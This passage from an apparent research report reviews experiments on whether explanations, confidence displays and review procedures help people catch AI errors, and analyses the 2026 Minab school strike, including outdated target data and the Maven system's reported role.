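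The result casts doubt on whether a date beside the old entry would have been enough to protect the yard. Dates in a target file might help more than the experiment suggests, because they differ from item to item and could show a reviewer which to check first. All the dots on the experiment's map were equally late, and Bryant and Smith did not test dates that varied.

### What the agent is doing, why, and what it expects

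The displays described so far add a number or a warning to an output. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) models what else an operator needs to know about an "agent", meaning software that plans or acts with some independence. The model draws on research into situation awareness, which distinguishes noticing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Its three levels are shown here for the recommendation to strike the yard.

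| Level | Operator's question | What the approval screen might show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the agent doing? | It proposes bombing three trucks in the yard tonight |
| 2 | Why? | The image label and the database entry agree, and the trucks may leave |
| 3 | What does it expect, and how surely? | It expects to destroy the trucks and damage one house, and the label's confidence is 0.87 |

A screen could display all of this accurately without any mention of irrigation pipe, though the second level would at least show that the recommendation depends on the database entry.

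Mercado and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, tested the model with people who directed several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. Participants completed eight missions with level 1 information, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three levels. In each set, the agent's first choice was wrong three times because it did not account for outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence. Participants made better decisions and trusted the agent more as they received more information, without taking longer or reporting a heavier workload.

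This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants reviewers to catch hidden assumptions, because people noticed when the agent's reasoning was incomplete. But the participants had access to the missing facts. If the agent planned to send a boat through an area the commander wanted to avoid, they could check the plan against the commander's message. The commander in the yard example has no such message about the farm cooperative. The experiment therefore supports showing reasons to people who know something the machine does not, but a legal adviser far from the town may know less than the machine.

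Later work generally supports the model. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2024), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed experiments from safety-critical work and found that transparency had a promising effect on situation awareness and performance without adding mental workload. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) again found benefits from greater transparency. It also tested feedback meant to bring people's trust into line with the aid's performance, but this did not help them use the aid more accurately, with or without greater transparency. If that holds for targeting, telling reviewers that they trust a system too much would help them less than showing them what its output depends on.

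People who oversee software want this information too. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that an AI system had graded, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. When they later designed their own interfaces, they wanted a clear account of their responsibilities and some insight into the system's abilities and decisions. Faas and colleagues ran these workshops to learn what overseers wanted, and did not measure whether the new designs would help anyone catch more mistakes.

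### The choices a display makes

Designers of an approval screen make several decisions that affect what reviewers notice. The experiments are much more relevant to some of these decisions than to others.

| Choice | What researchers compared | What remains untested in these experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Number or word | A bar and a row of dots, with no clear winner | A percentage against a word such as "probable" |
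| Overall reliability or confidence in this case | Both, with better results for case-by-case confidence among pilots | Whether it still helps when the confidence is wrong |
| Description or instruction | Both, among pilots | The same choice in a target file |
| Reasons shown or hidden | Different amounts of an agent's reasoning | Reasons that are false or misleading |
| Evidence before or after the recommendation | Nothing | Whether the order changes the decision |
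| Contrary evidence shown or hidden | Nothing | Whether reviewers use it when it is there |
| Age of the source shown or hidden | A warning about a uniform ten-second delay | A separate date for each item |

A targeting display, like a cockpit display, can describe the situation or tell the operator what to do. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches in icy conditions. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that described the icing problem, and nine had a command display that told them what to do. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were wrong, pilots using them did worse than those with no aid, especially with the command display.

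A label such as "missile transporter" resembles a status display, while a proposal to drop a particular bomb on a particular truck resembles a command. A pilot who reads a wrong description still has to choose a response, which gives them another chance to notice the error. The yard's approval screen goes straight from the evidence to a choice between two buttons. A force could instead ask the commander to confirm what the trucks are before showing the proposed attack.

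The order of evidence should not affect the final odds if the reviewer gives each piece the same weight in either order, because each piece multiplies the odds by its weight. If the odds that a truck is a missile transporter start at 1 to 9, the shape of the load multiplies them by 3 and the model's label by 6, the result is 18 to 9, or two chances in three. But an analyst who has already read the label "missile transporter" may see a missile in a shape that would otherwise have looked like pipe. If that raises the weight of the shape from 3 to 6, the odds become 36 to 9, or four chances in five, because the analyst has counted part of the label twice.

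A simple experiment could measure this by having some analysts describe the load before they see the label and others afterwards. Showing the evidence first is unlikely to be a complete remedy, because it can protect a reviewer's judgement only if the evidence is good enough to support one. In Spain and Bliss's experiment, students always saw the image before the aid's advice, but they still followed the advice when the image was poor.

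Mercado's participants also received information that conflicted with the agent's plan, but the researchers did not compare screens that showed this information with screens that omitted it. For the yard, the most useful comparison would be to show one group of reviewers the land registry extract beside the recommendation, put it behind a link for a second group, and omit it for a third. If only the first group noticed the extract, merely making it available in the system would provide little protection.

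*Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* describes two ways for a military map to show the level of certainty in software's identification of a target. One adds a label to the map, and the other uses a dot that shows more information when the user hovers over it. The dot keeps a crowded map readable, but a user who sees no reason for doubt may never hover over it. The project built a repeatable simulation for comparing such designs, so a force could test whether users check the dot before choosing a design.

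### From the simulator to a target file

Most of these experiments involved students or other volunteers, and the professional groups were small. Experiments with real weapons are rarer still. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003), soldiers fired live ammunition while wearing goggles that dimmed their sight, but only 12 took part, all military police. Nobody in a simulator risks killing a family or letting a missile reach their own base, and it isn't obvious which way fear of either would sway a reviewer's judgment.

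The machines in these experiments also made mistakes far more often than a force would expect from a system in use. Mercado's agent was wrong in three missions out of eight, and even the most confident advice in Spain and Bliss's study was wrong a quarter of the time. Frequent mistakes give researchers enough data, but they also keep participants alert. A reviewer who has approved 200 correct recommendations in a row may check the next one much less carefully.

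Each participant also made the whole decision alone, from one display. But a target file passes through several people, and any of them may leave out a doubt that an earlier display showed.

A force could fill some of these gaps by testing its own reviewers on old files with known correct answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new screen cuts approvals of wrong recommendations from 30% to 20%, it would need about 290 judgements of wrong recommendations on each of the old and new screens, assuming that the judgements are independent. If one real recommendation in 100 is wrong, reviewers would have to process about 29,000 routine files per screen to encounter that many, and someone would then have to establish which were wrong. Planting known errors among routine files would be much quicker, provided that the planted files could never reach a unit able to carry out the strike.

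## Experiments on explanations: whether people catch more machine errors

A force that planted known errors among its routine files would still have to decide what to count. Suppose 80 of 100 recommendations are right, and reviewers see them either on display A or on display B, which is the same but adds an explanation. The last row shows a reviewer who approves everything without looking.

| | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Agreement | Total errors |
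|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display A | 76 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 90 | 18 |
| Display B | 78 of 80 | 17 of 20 | 95 | 19 |
| No review | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 100 | 20 |

With display B, agreement rises from 90 to 95, and the reviewers might well report more trust in the system, but they make one more error. Agreement and trust are therefore poor measures of a review. The total number of errors is not much better, since a reviewer who accepts every recommendation makes only one more error than a reviewer using display B. Over-reliance is a better measure. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) calculates it as the share of wrong outputs that a person accepts. In this example, that share is 70% with display A and 85% with display B.

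The two kinds of error also do different harm, since accepting a wrong recommendation can kill a family and rejecting a right one can leave a missile ready to fire. If the first error is *k* times as bad as the second, the total harm is 14*k* + 4 with display A and 17*k* + 2 with display B. Display B is better only if *k* is below two-thirds, so a force that considered a wrong strike at least as bad as a missed target would prefer display A.

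Rejecting an output is not always the cautious choice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified the Iranian airliner the ship shot down as civilian, and that the crew rejected the identification. Wood blames the same disaster partly on overconfidence in the system. An experiment has to count both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected outputs to tell which error a display encourages.

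All these measures judge reviewers by how each case turned out. Fok and Weld (2023) object to this in *In Search of Verifiability*. If two identical loan applications receive the same advice, and one borrower repays while the other defaults, it makes little sense to say that following the advice was appropriate in only one case. They would call reliance appropriate whenever a reviewer could expect the machine to do better than the reviewer would alone. This standard is fairer to the reviewer and resembles the law's test of a reasonable commander. But a reviewer whose machine is generally more accurate than they are could meet it by approving everything, and would then catch no errors. To learn whether a display helps people notice wrong recommendations, researchers still have to count how many wrong ones people accept over many cases.

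### Explanations that raise agreement

In early experiments, people who received explained advice did better than people working alone, but the gain may not have come from the explanations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noted that the model in those experiments was usually far more accurate than the people. In one test of spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the model 87%, and people with the model's help about 75%. Anything that makes people agree with such a model more often will raise their score, even if they learn nothing from it.

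Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The model was right 84% of the time on the reviews and 65% on the logic questions. Some participants saw only its answer and confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted text in the review or a short argument for the answer.

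On beer reviews, people who saw the model's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people without help. Those who also saw an explanation of the answer were right 88% of the time, not significantly different from the 89% without it. For beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made the model's answers more persuasive whether or not they were correct, so people became more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The two effects largely cancelled out.

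With book reviews, however, explaining the model's answer raised people's accuracy by five points when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the model's mistakes on this task and learned to rely on it less. They could learn this because they found out after every answer whether they had been right.

The researchers also tried a display that gave reasons for both answers when the model's confidence was low, and only for its first choice otherwise. People agreed with the model less often when its confidence was low, as intended, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, since doubting the model did not show them which answer was right. Reasons for both "missile transporter" and "farm truck" on the yard's approval screen might likewise make the commander hesitate without adding any information about the load.

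### Explanations that make checking cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues think that people weigh up, often without noticing, whether checking is worth the effort. In its simplest form, a person checks if

chance that the output is wrong × value of catching the error > effort of checking.

An explanation can reduce over-reliance by making the machine's answer easier to check. It won't if reading the explanation takes about as long as doing the task, which the researchers think was true of many earlier experiments.

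Researchers used mazes to test whether explanations help people catch a model's errors. In the first experiment, 340 people had to choose which of four exits was the real one, with help from a simulated model that was right 80% of the time. Half saw only the model's answer, and the others also saw its path drawn on the maze. When the answer was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it would find the mistake.

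The path made no notable difference on small and medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance on the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares. There, people could check the answer by following the path instead of solving a hard maze themselves. In later experiments, over-reliance fell further when the explanation was easier to follow. It also fell when people earned more money for correct answers.

Few real explanations are as helpful as these, because every wrong answer in the mazes came with a visible mistake.

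The inequality also implies that if one output in 100 is wrong instead of one in five, catching an error has to be worth 20 times as much to justify the same effort. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Improving the software may therefore make reviewers less likely to catch the errors that remain.

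### Verifying the answer

Fok and Weld account for these mixed results by arguing that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. If a model answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence saying so in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can quickly confirm the answer. If a model calls a film review positive and highlights some praise, the reader still doesn't know whether the reviewer went on to call the film terrible.

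Fok and Weld list 29 tests of explanations. In five, the explanations let people verify the answer, and in all five, people working with the model did better than either people or the model alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but so did people who saw only the model's answer and confidence. Fok and Weld sorted the studies after the results were known, so the list supports their idea but doesn't really test it.

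When an explanation does not allow verification, a reviewer who judges the recommendation by its reason can be misled in two ways. The reviewer would approve a wrong recommendation if the reason were sensible, as when a model identifies missiles from long shapes under tarpaulins that turn out to be pipe. The reviewer would also reject a correct recommendation if the reason were bad, as when a model relies on the wall around a yard that does contain missiles.

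A model that is usually wrong can still help a person who can check its answers. Suppose a person working alone is right 80% of the time, the model is right 10% of the time, and the person can always recognise a correct answer. The person uses the model's answer when it is right and otherwise works alone, and so is right 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% of the time.

On this account, being able to check an explanation matters more for a single decision than whether the explanation accurately describes how the model reached its recommendation. The land registry extract would let the commander test the recommendation to strike the yard, even though the model never used it, while a perfectly accurate account of the model's calculations would not. An approval screen may therefore need to show different information from a developer's tool.

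Some answers cannot be verified at all. Fok and Weld give the example of predicting whether someone will commit another crime, which depends partly on things that neither a human nor the model can observe. The same is true of a score for whether a man belongs to an armed group, because a reviewer could confirm every phone call behind the score without confirming that he is a member.

### Committing to a view first

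A military force can also change the review procedure without changing the explanation. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated model suggested replacements and gave reasons. Some participants saw both immediately, as on most displays. Others followed one of three procedures meant to make them think: they chose before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they asked.

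Overall, these procedures reduced over-reliance compared with the ordinary displays, but people still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have chosen better alone. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. Vasconcelos and colleagues add that the procedures made people less likely to accept correct suggestions.

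A 30-second wait for each of the yard's sixty daily candidates would add only half an hour to the day. Having an analyst describe every load before seeing the label would take longer, and a commander who judged that procedure by how much the staff liked it would probably abandon it.

Making a judgment before seeing the software's recommendation protects a reviewer only if that judgment is independent of the software. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* suggests that it may not stay so. In its experiments, people who had worked with a biased model kept making its errors after the researchers took the model away, and the bias spread to ambiguous cases. An analyst who has used one detection model for a year might therefore repeat its mistakes before any label appears, for example by taking a shape under a tarpaulin for a missile transporter.

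### Pooling the experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined over 100 experiments to see how people perform with AI on average. To compare different tasks, they divided each difference in average scores by the spread of the scores:

*g* = (average of one group − average of the other) ÷ standard deviation,

with a small correction for experiments with few people. People working with AI scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever of the two did better alone. The combination brought gains when people were better than the AI and losses when the AI was better.

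Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations above people alone. In the 171 results that also included AI working alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of people alone or AI alone. The earlier pattern therefore also appears in studies of generative AI.

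In the newer analysis, gains over people working alone were larger in studies that included explanations. This is the most favourable recent evidence for explanations, but it does not show that they helped people catch errors. If the AI is better than the person, an explanation that only makes the person agree with it more often will also raise the score, as in the fake hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory because studies with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways.

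These averages are not a good argument for removing the reviewer. A person who knows that a farm cooperative bought the yard can catch an error the software cannot detect, even if the software is more accurate on every other file. The newer analysis also found better results when people and AI divided the work. A force might have the software find vehicles and the reviewer check who owns the site and how old each record is, instead of having both judge the same image.

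### Simulated strike decisions

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to imagine directing an armed drone. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. Participants then saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One image reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

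| | 135 students | 423 adults online |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification after disagreement | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy after disagreement | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The adults ended up doing worse than chance. The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, people changed their identification in 67.9% of cases when a humanoid robot disagreed and in 65.1% when a plain machine disagreed through a text box. They were less willing to give up an identification of civilians than one of enemies, which suggests some reluctance to kill even in a simulation.

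Changing their minds was less foolish than the table suggests. Suppose someone who is right 72% of the time believes that the robot is right 80% of the time and that their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the chance that the robot is right would be

(0.80 × 0.28) ÷ (0.80 × 0.28 + 0.20 × 0.72) = 61%,

so switching would be the better bet. The mistake lay in the belief about the robot. Participants in the second experiment rated it as more capable than themselves, although it had warned them that it could be wrong and they had no record of its performance. They also had nothing left to check, because the symbol had gone. The experiment shows how readily people defer to advice they cannot test, but it did not try an explanation or an honest track record as a remedy. Holbrook and colleagues also stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures.

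Another experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), taught 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft by the shape of their wings and tails, which gave them a way to check advice. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. After advice from the AI, the estimated chance that people changed their answer was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, these rates combine changes towards right and wrong answers, so, like rates of agreement, they don't by themselves measure how well people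 reviewed the advice.

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to identify the aircraft, cadets switched to the AI's answer an estimated 8.3% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 18.2% for the survey group. These estimates adjust for differences such as sex and practice scores.

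Training may not be the reason for this encouraging result. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after many more people had used AI tools. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of their practice answers right compared with 52% for the public, and a statistical adjustment may not fully remove that advantage.

The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. The researchers chose right and wrong advice at random, so the tested adviser was no more likely to be right than the untested one. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust, but the cadets were relying on a claim about testing, which protects a reviewer only if the claim is true.

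Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure probably includes many trials in which people had nothing to change because their first answer already matched the advice. About half of the cadets' 516 trials must have involved correct advice. If all 229 reported "rejections" were real, the cadets would have rejected correct advice almost nine times in ten, which is implausible for people this good at the task. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that cadets ignore good advice.

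People gave way far more often in Holbrook's drone simulation than in the aircraft task, but the figures need adjusting before comparison because wrong advice in the aircraft task sometimes matched a wrong answer the person had already given. If people were as accurate in the main task as during practice, wrong advice contradicted the cadets in about 77% of cases, and they gave way in about 11% of those. The same rough calculation gives 35% for the public. Holbrook's figures were 58% and 67%. A likely reason for the difference is that people in the aircraft task could compare what they had seen with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory.

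People may be more sceptical when the question is moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants often doubted that a computer could understand right and wrong, and none who had a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. These are self-reports, and people who over-rely on a machine may not realise it. If the difference is real, a commander might question the software's assessment that four deaths are acceptable but accept its label for the trucks, even though the assessment depends on that label.

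### DARPA's explainable AI programme

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched a programme on explainable AI in 2016 to help users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems (quoted in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, 2025). The word "appropriately" is important because a good explanation of a bad system should reduce trust.

One of its teams reports in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) that the explanations had to serve users, not developers, and that extremely technical systems were hard to describe in everyday terms. These difficulties surfaced in the team's user studies.

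For its final study, the team built a small game inside StarCraft II, a strategy video game. People played without help, then with AI helpers, and then with the helpers again after receiving explanations. They could choose when to use a helper and select any of its past actions on a timeline to examine. The team recorded how well they played and what they believed about the AI.

This design is closer to Wood's idea of a handler than to an approval screen, because players could learn a helper's strengths and weaknesses and plan around them. Players also had to decide when to use the helper, which rewarded them for understanding it. But they had more practice by the time they received explanations, so better play in the last stage would be convincing evidence that explanations help only if a comparison group had practised for as long without them.

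### From volunteers to targeting staff

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that catching errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available ways of intervening work. Most of the civilian tasks met the first condition, because participants had the beer review, the maze or the meal in front of them. But nothing on the yard's approval screen shows what is in the trucks, which limits professionals as much as volunteers.

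Trained staff should do better on the second condition. An imagery analyst may notice that a load is too short to be a missile, which most volunteers would miss. The newer analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people recruited through online task platforms tended to benefit less from AI than other participants. Experiments like those of Bansal and Buçinca may therefore understate what professionals can gain. But skill in reading images would not help a legal adviser judge a score assigned to a person, and the cadets were tested only on identifying aircraft.

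Time pressure should increase over-reliance because it leaves reviewers less time to check. High stakes should reduce it, since the maze experiments suggest that people check more carefully when catching an error is more valuable. None of the experiments described here combined trained targeting staff, a real deadline and real consequences, so they do not show which effect would be stronger.

A force could measure part of this by planting errors and giving half of its reviewers five minutes per file and the other half thirty. If a current ownership record reduced over-reliance only among reviewers with thirty minutes, the force would know that its reviewers needed more time as well as better information.

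## Investigations of wrong strikes: what the reviewers were not shown

Researchers who plant errors in an experiment know from the start which recommendations are wrong, but investigators of a real strike have to work backwards from the damage. They look for the fact that should have stopped the attack and the point where it went missing. The most closely examined recent case is the strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran.

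### What happened in Minab

Shajareh Tayyebeh school taught boys on the ground floor and girls upstairs. It stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. When the war began that morning, teachers started phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. According to witness accounts collected by Airwars (2026), the first missile hit between about 11.16 and 11.20, and a second hit shortly afterwards. Staff had moved some of the children to the prayer room for safety, but the second missile hit that room too.

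Several kinds of evidence point to the United States. Weapons specialists identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile, and the investigative group Bellingcat located a video of a Tomahawk hitting the base next door. As far as outside experts know, no other party to the war has Tomahawks. A Reuters investigation, published by The Business Standard as *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, reports that a map the Pentagon showed on 4 March marked a strike at Minab's location.

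The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which reports to the UN Human Rights Council, ruled out a stray missile. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) quotes its finding that the school building "was the intended point of impact". The mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the base.

The US government has not accepted responsibility. President Trump first blamed Iran. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told Congress that the strike "correlated" with an American one. He also described the target as "the girl's school that is an active IRGC base", which treats the school and the base next to it as one site, much as the target records reportedly did.

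Counts of the dead changed as families and forensic staff identified remains. *UN rights chief urges US to conclude probe* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, gives Iran's March figure as more than 175. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) gives a lower figure from UN and Iranian officials. In April, the prosecutor of Minab county reduced the official total from 168 to 156. *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (Global Issues, 2026) reports the UN mission's figure, though other accounts of the mission's report give 156 or 157.

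| Source | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, March | More than 175 | Not given separately |
| UN and Iranian officials, March | At least 168 | More than 100 under 12 |
| Minab prosecutor, April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| UN mission, September | More than 150 | About 120 |
| Airwars, October | 157 to 168 | 123 to 125 |

The prosecutor's count and Airwars' minimum deserve the most weight, because both are based on lists of named people. The prosecutor's total includes a six-month-old fetus. Airwars first found independent sources for 152 of the deaths and raised its minimum as more sources appeared. The figure of 175 that Defense One used matches the early Iranian count and is probably too high.

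### How the school stayed on the target list

Public satellite images that Amnesty International analysed and Livingstone cites show that the wall separating the building from the base was built between 2013 and 2016. Such images also showed coloured walls by 2018 and playground markings in the months before the strike. Reuters found that the school had a public website with dozens of photographs of its pupils and an entry in a local business listing.

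Accounts of what happened inside the American targeting system come almost entirely from unnamed officials. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had made a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible for the strike. It reported that officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Ali and Stewart (2026), reporting for Reuters the same day, also cited sources who described outdated targeting data. The Washington Post, in a story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), described a probable intelligence error on the target list.

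In June, Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg that an analyst studying possible future targets in Iran had noticed years earlier that a site listed as a naval base now contained a school (translated into Russian as ИноСМИ's *Обо всем знали*, 2026). The analyst recorded this in a digital intelligence system, in 2019 according to one source. That system had no link to the official database from which the United States develops its targets, so the note never reached the commanders. Other people checked the site repeatedly in later years and did not correct the entry.

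The New York Times had earlier reported a slightly different version, in which the analyst told one other person that the building looked like a school. Both versions could be true. The Associated Press also reported that one analyst had identified the school, in a reconstruction carried by Iron Mountain Daily News (2026).

The New York Times also reported that targeting staff used images nobody had updated for seven years. If so, the images dated from about 2019, at least three years after the wall appeared and a year after the coloured walls became visible from space. They may well have shown that the building no longer belonged to the base. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* supports this reading, since its sources say that officials failed to recognise subtle changes in satellite imagery. The age of the images was probably only part of the problem,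 because somebody also had to notice what they showed and change the database.

The official database, known as MIDB, was slow to change. It dates from the 1980s and depends on people typing in updates. Manson reports that at least two other databases, which analysts use for notes on imagery, have never been connected to it. In the mid-2010s, some target data for low-priority places, such as parts of Syria, was 10 to 20 years out of date. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, intelligence staff began updating several thousand old targets there, and the most important ones took more than a year. The Pentagon plans to replace MIDB with a more automated system called MARS, but the project is running late.

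CNN reported, in a story carried by Egypt Independent, that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in critical databases that intelligence on possible targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. On this account, the commanders had no record in front of them that identified the site as a school, but the warnings gave them a reason to check again.

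CNN's account leaves unclear whether such a warning concerned the whole list or a particular building, and the difference matters. If 1% of the buildings on a list change use each year, about 10% (1 − 0.99¹⁰) will have changed at least once after ten years without updates. Commanders given a general warning about a list of 1,000 would then know that around 100 entries were suspect, but not which ones. Bryant and Smith's volunteers had a similar problem with the late map, and warning them made no measurable difference. Unlike those volunteers, a commander planning a war can order new pictures or postpone the strike.

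The UN mission concluded that the United States acted with "recklessness" and that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence" (quoted in Anzalone, *UN Report*, 2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that relying on outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the duty to verify requires.

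The mission is a stronger source on the strike than on the targeting process. Its chair, Sara Hossain, told the Human Rights Council that investigators had no access to Iran and that the findings capture only part of what happened, according to UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026). They interviewed 73 witnesses for a report that also covers Iran's killing of protesters. The mission cites civil society organisations that thought poor verification and outdated intelligence most likely caused the error. No published account of its report suggests that the mission saw the American target file.

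### What Maven contributed

Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Semafor's sources blame the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists before a war. The sources think AI would be unlikely to make this mistake.

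These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because "recommended" can mean different things. Maven might have retrieved the old entry and listed it, or ranked it above others because naval bases counted as valuable. In either case, the software would have carried forward a factual error already in the database. Or one of Maven's models might have used recent images to misclassify the building as military, which would have been a new error. The published reports do not say which happened.

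The software could have made the strike more likely even if it only passed on an old entry. It could have shortened the time between finding the entry and approving the attack, or produced so many targets that nobody had time to check each one. It could also have made no difference, since a team working by hand from the same database might have chosen the same building. To tell which happened, investigators would need records of what Maven displayed, when it displayed it and how long each reviewer spent on the file.

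David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision. He did not conduct the inquiry, and his statement does not establish what the person making the decision could see on the screen.

The Pentagon's inquiry may have found the answers. Cooper appointed an Air Force general from outside his command to lead it. One of Manson's sources said that the investigators submitted their report in April and that Central Command was still reviewing it in June, but Cooper told Congress on 19 May that the inquiry was still in progress. The investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, but the Pentagon delayed a related review of the intelligence, according to CNN reporting summarised in The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, the Associated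 Press still found "no final accounting of what happened", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). By late October, the Pentagon had not published its findings.

### What would have revealed each fact

An explanation of Maven's output and a record of provenance would have shown reviewers different parts of this chain. The table depends on the reports from unnamed officials being right.

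| Missing fact | Where it was | Would an explanation of the model show it? | Would provenance in the file show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wall separated the building from the base | Satellite images | Only if the model had examined images showing the wall | No, though it could say which images to open |
| An analyst had noted a school | A separate intelligence system | No | Only if somebody had linked the systems |
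| Later checks had left the entry as it was | Review records, if anyone kept them | No | Yes, though it might look reassuring |
| The images were seven years old | The date on the images | No | Yes |
| The school had a website and a business listing | The internet | No | No |
| Why Maven put the site forward | Maven itself | Yes, if the explanation was faithful | In part, by naming the entry it used |

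An explanation would have been useful mainly for the last fact. If Maven relied on the old entry, a faithful explanation might have read "listed as an IRGC naval facility", which would have described the software's reason accurately but repeated the error. It could still have helped a suspicious reviewer by showing that the whole recommendation was based on one database entry.

Provenance is more useful, but it also has gaps. The analyst's note, for example, never became part of the entry's history. To find the note, a reviewer would have needed software that searched every intelligence system for the same coordinates, or a colleague who remembered it.

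The later checks are more worrying because recording them could have made the file look more reliable. A note that somebody had reviewed the entry two years earlier would suggest that the building was still military. The note would need to state what the earlier reviewer had looked at, such as "confirmed from 2019 imagery" rather than just "reviewed", so that the next person could question the evidence.

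Neither an explanation nor provenance would have revealed the website. Finding it required someone to ask whether civilians used the building and then search outside the military's own records.

### The later changes to Maven

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the platform since the strike. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a September Bloomberg report, says that Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts decide whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more open-source data on civilian activity near targets and tightened its procedures for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before a strike.

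These changes address the right failures. Comparing the database entry with a local business listing could plausibly have flagged the school, and a fresh review could have found the playground. But Bloomberg's reporting, at least as summarised there, includes no test results showing how many outdated entries the new flags find or how often the flags are wrong.

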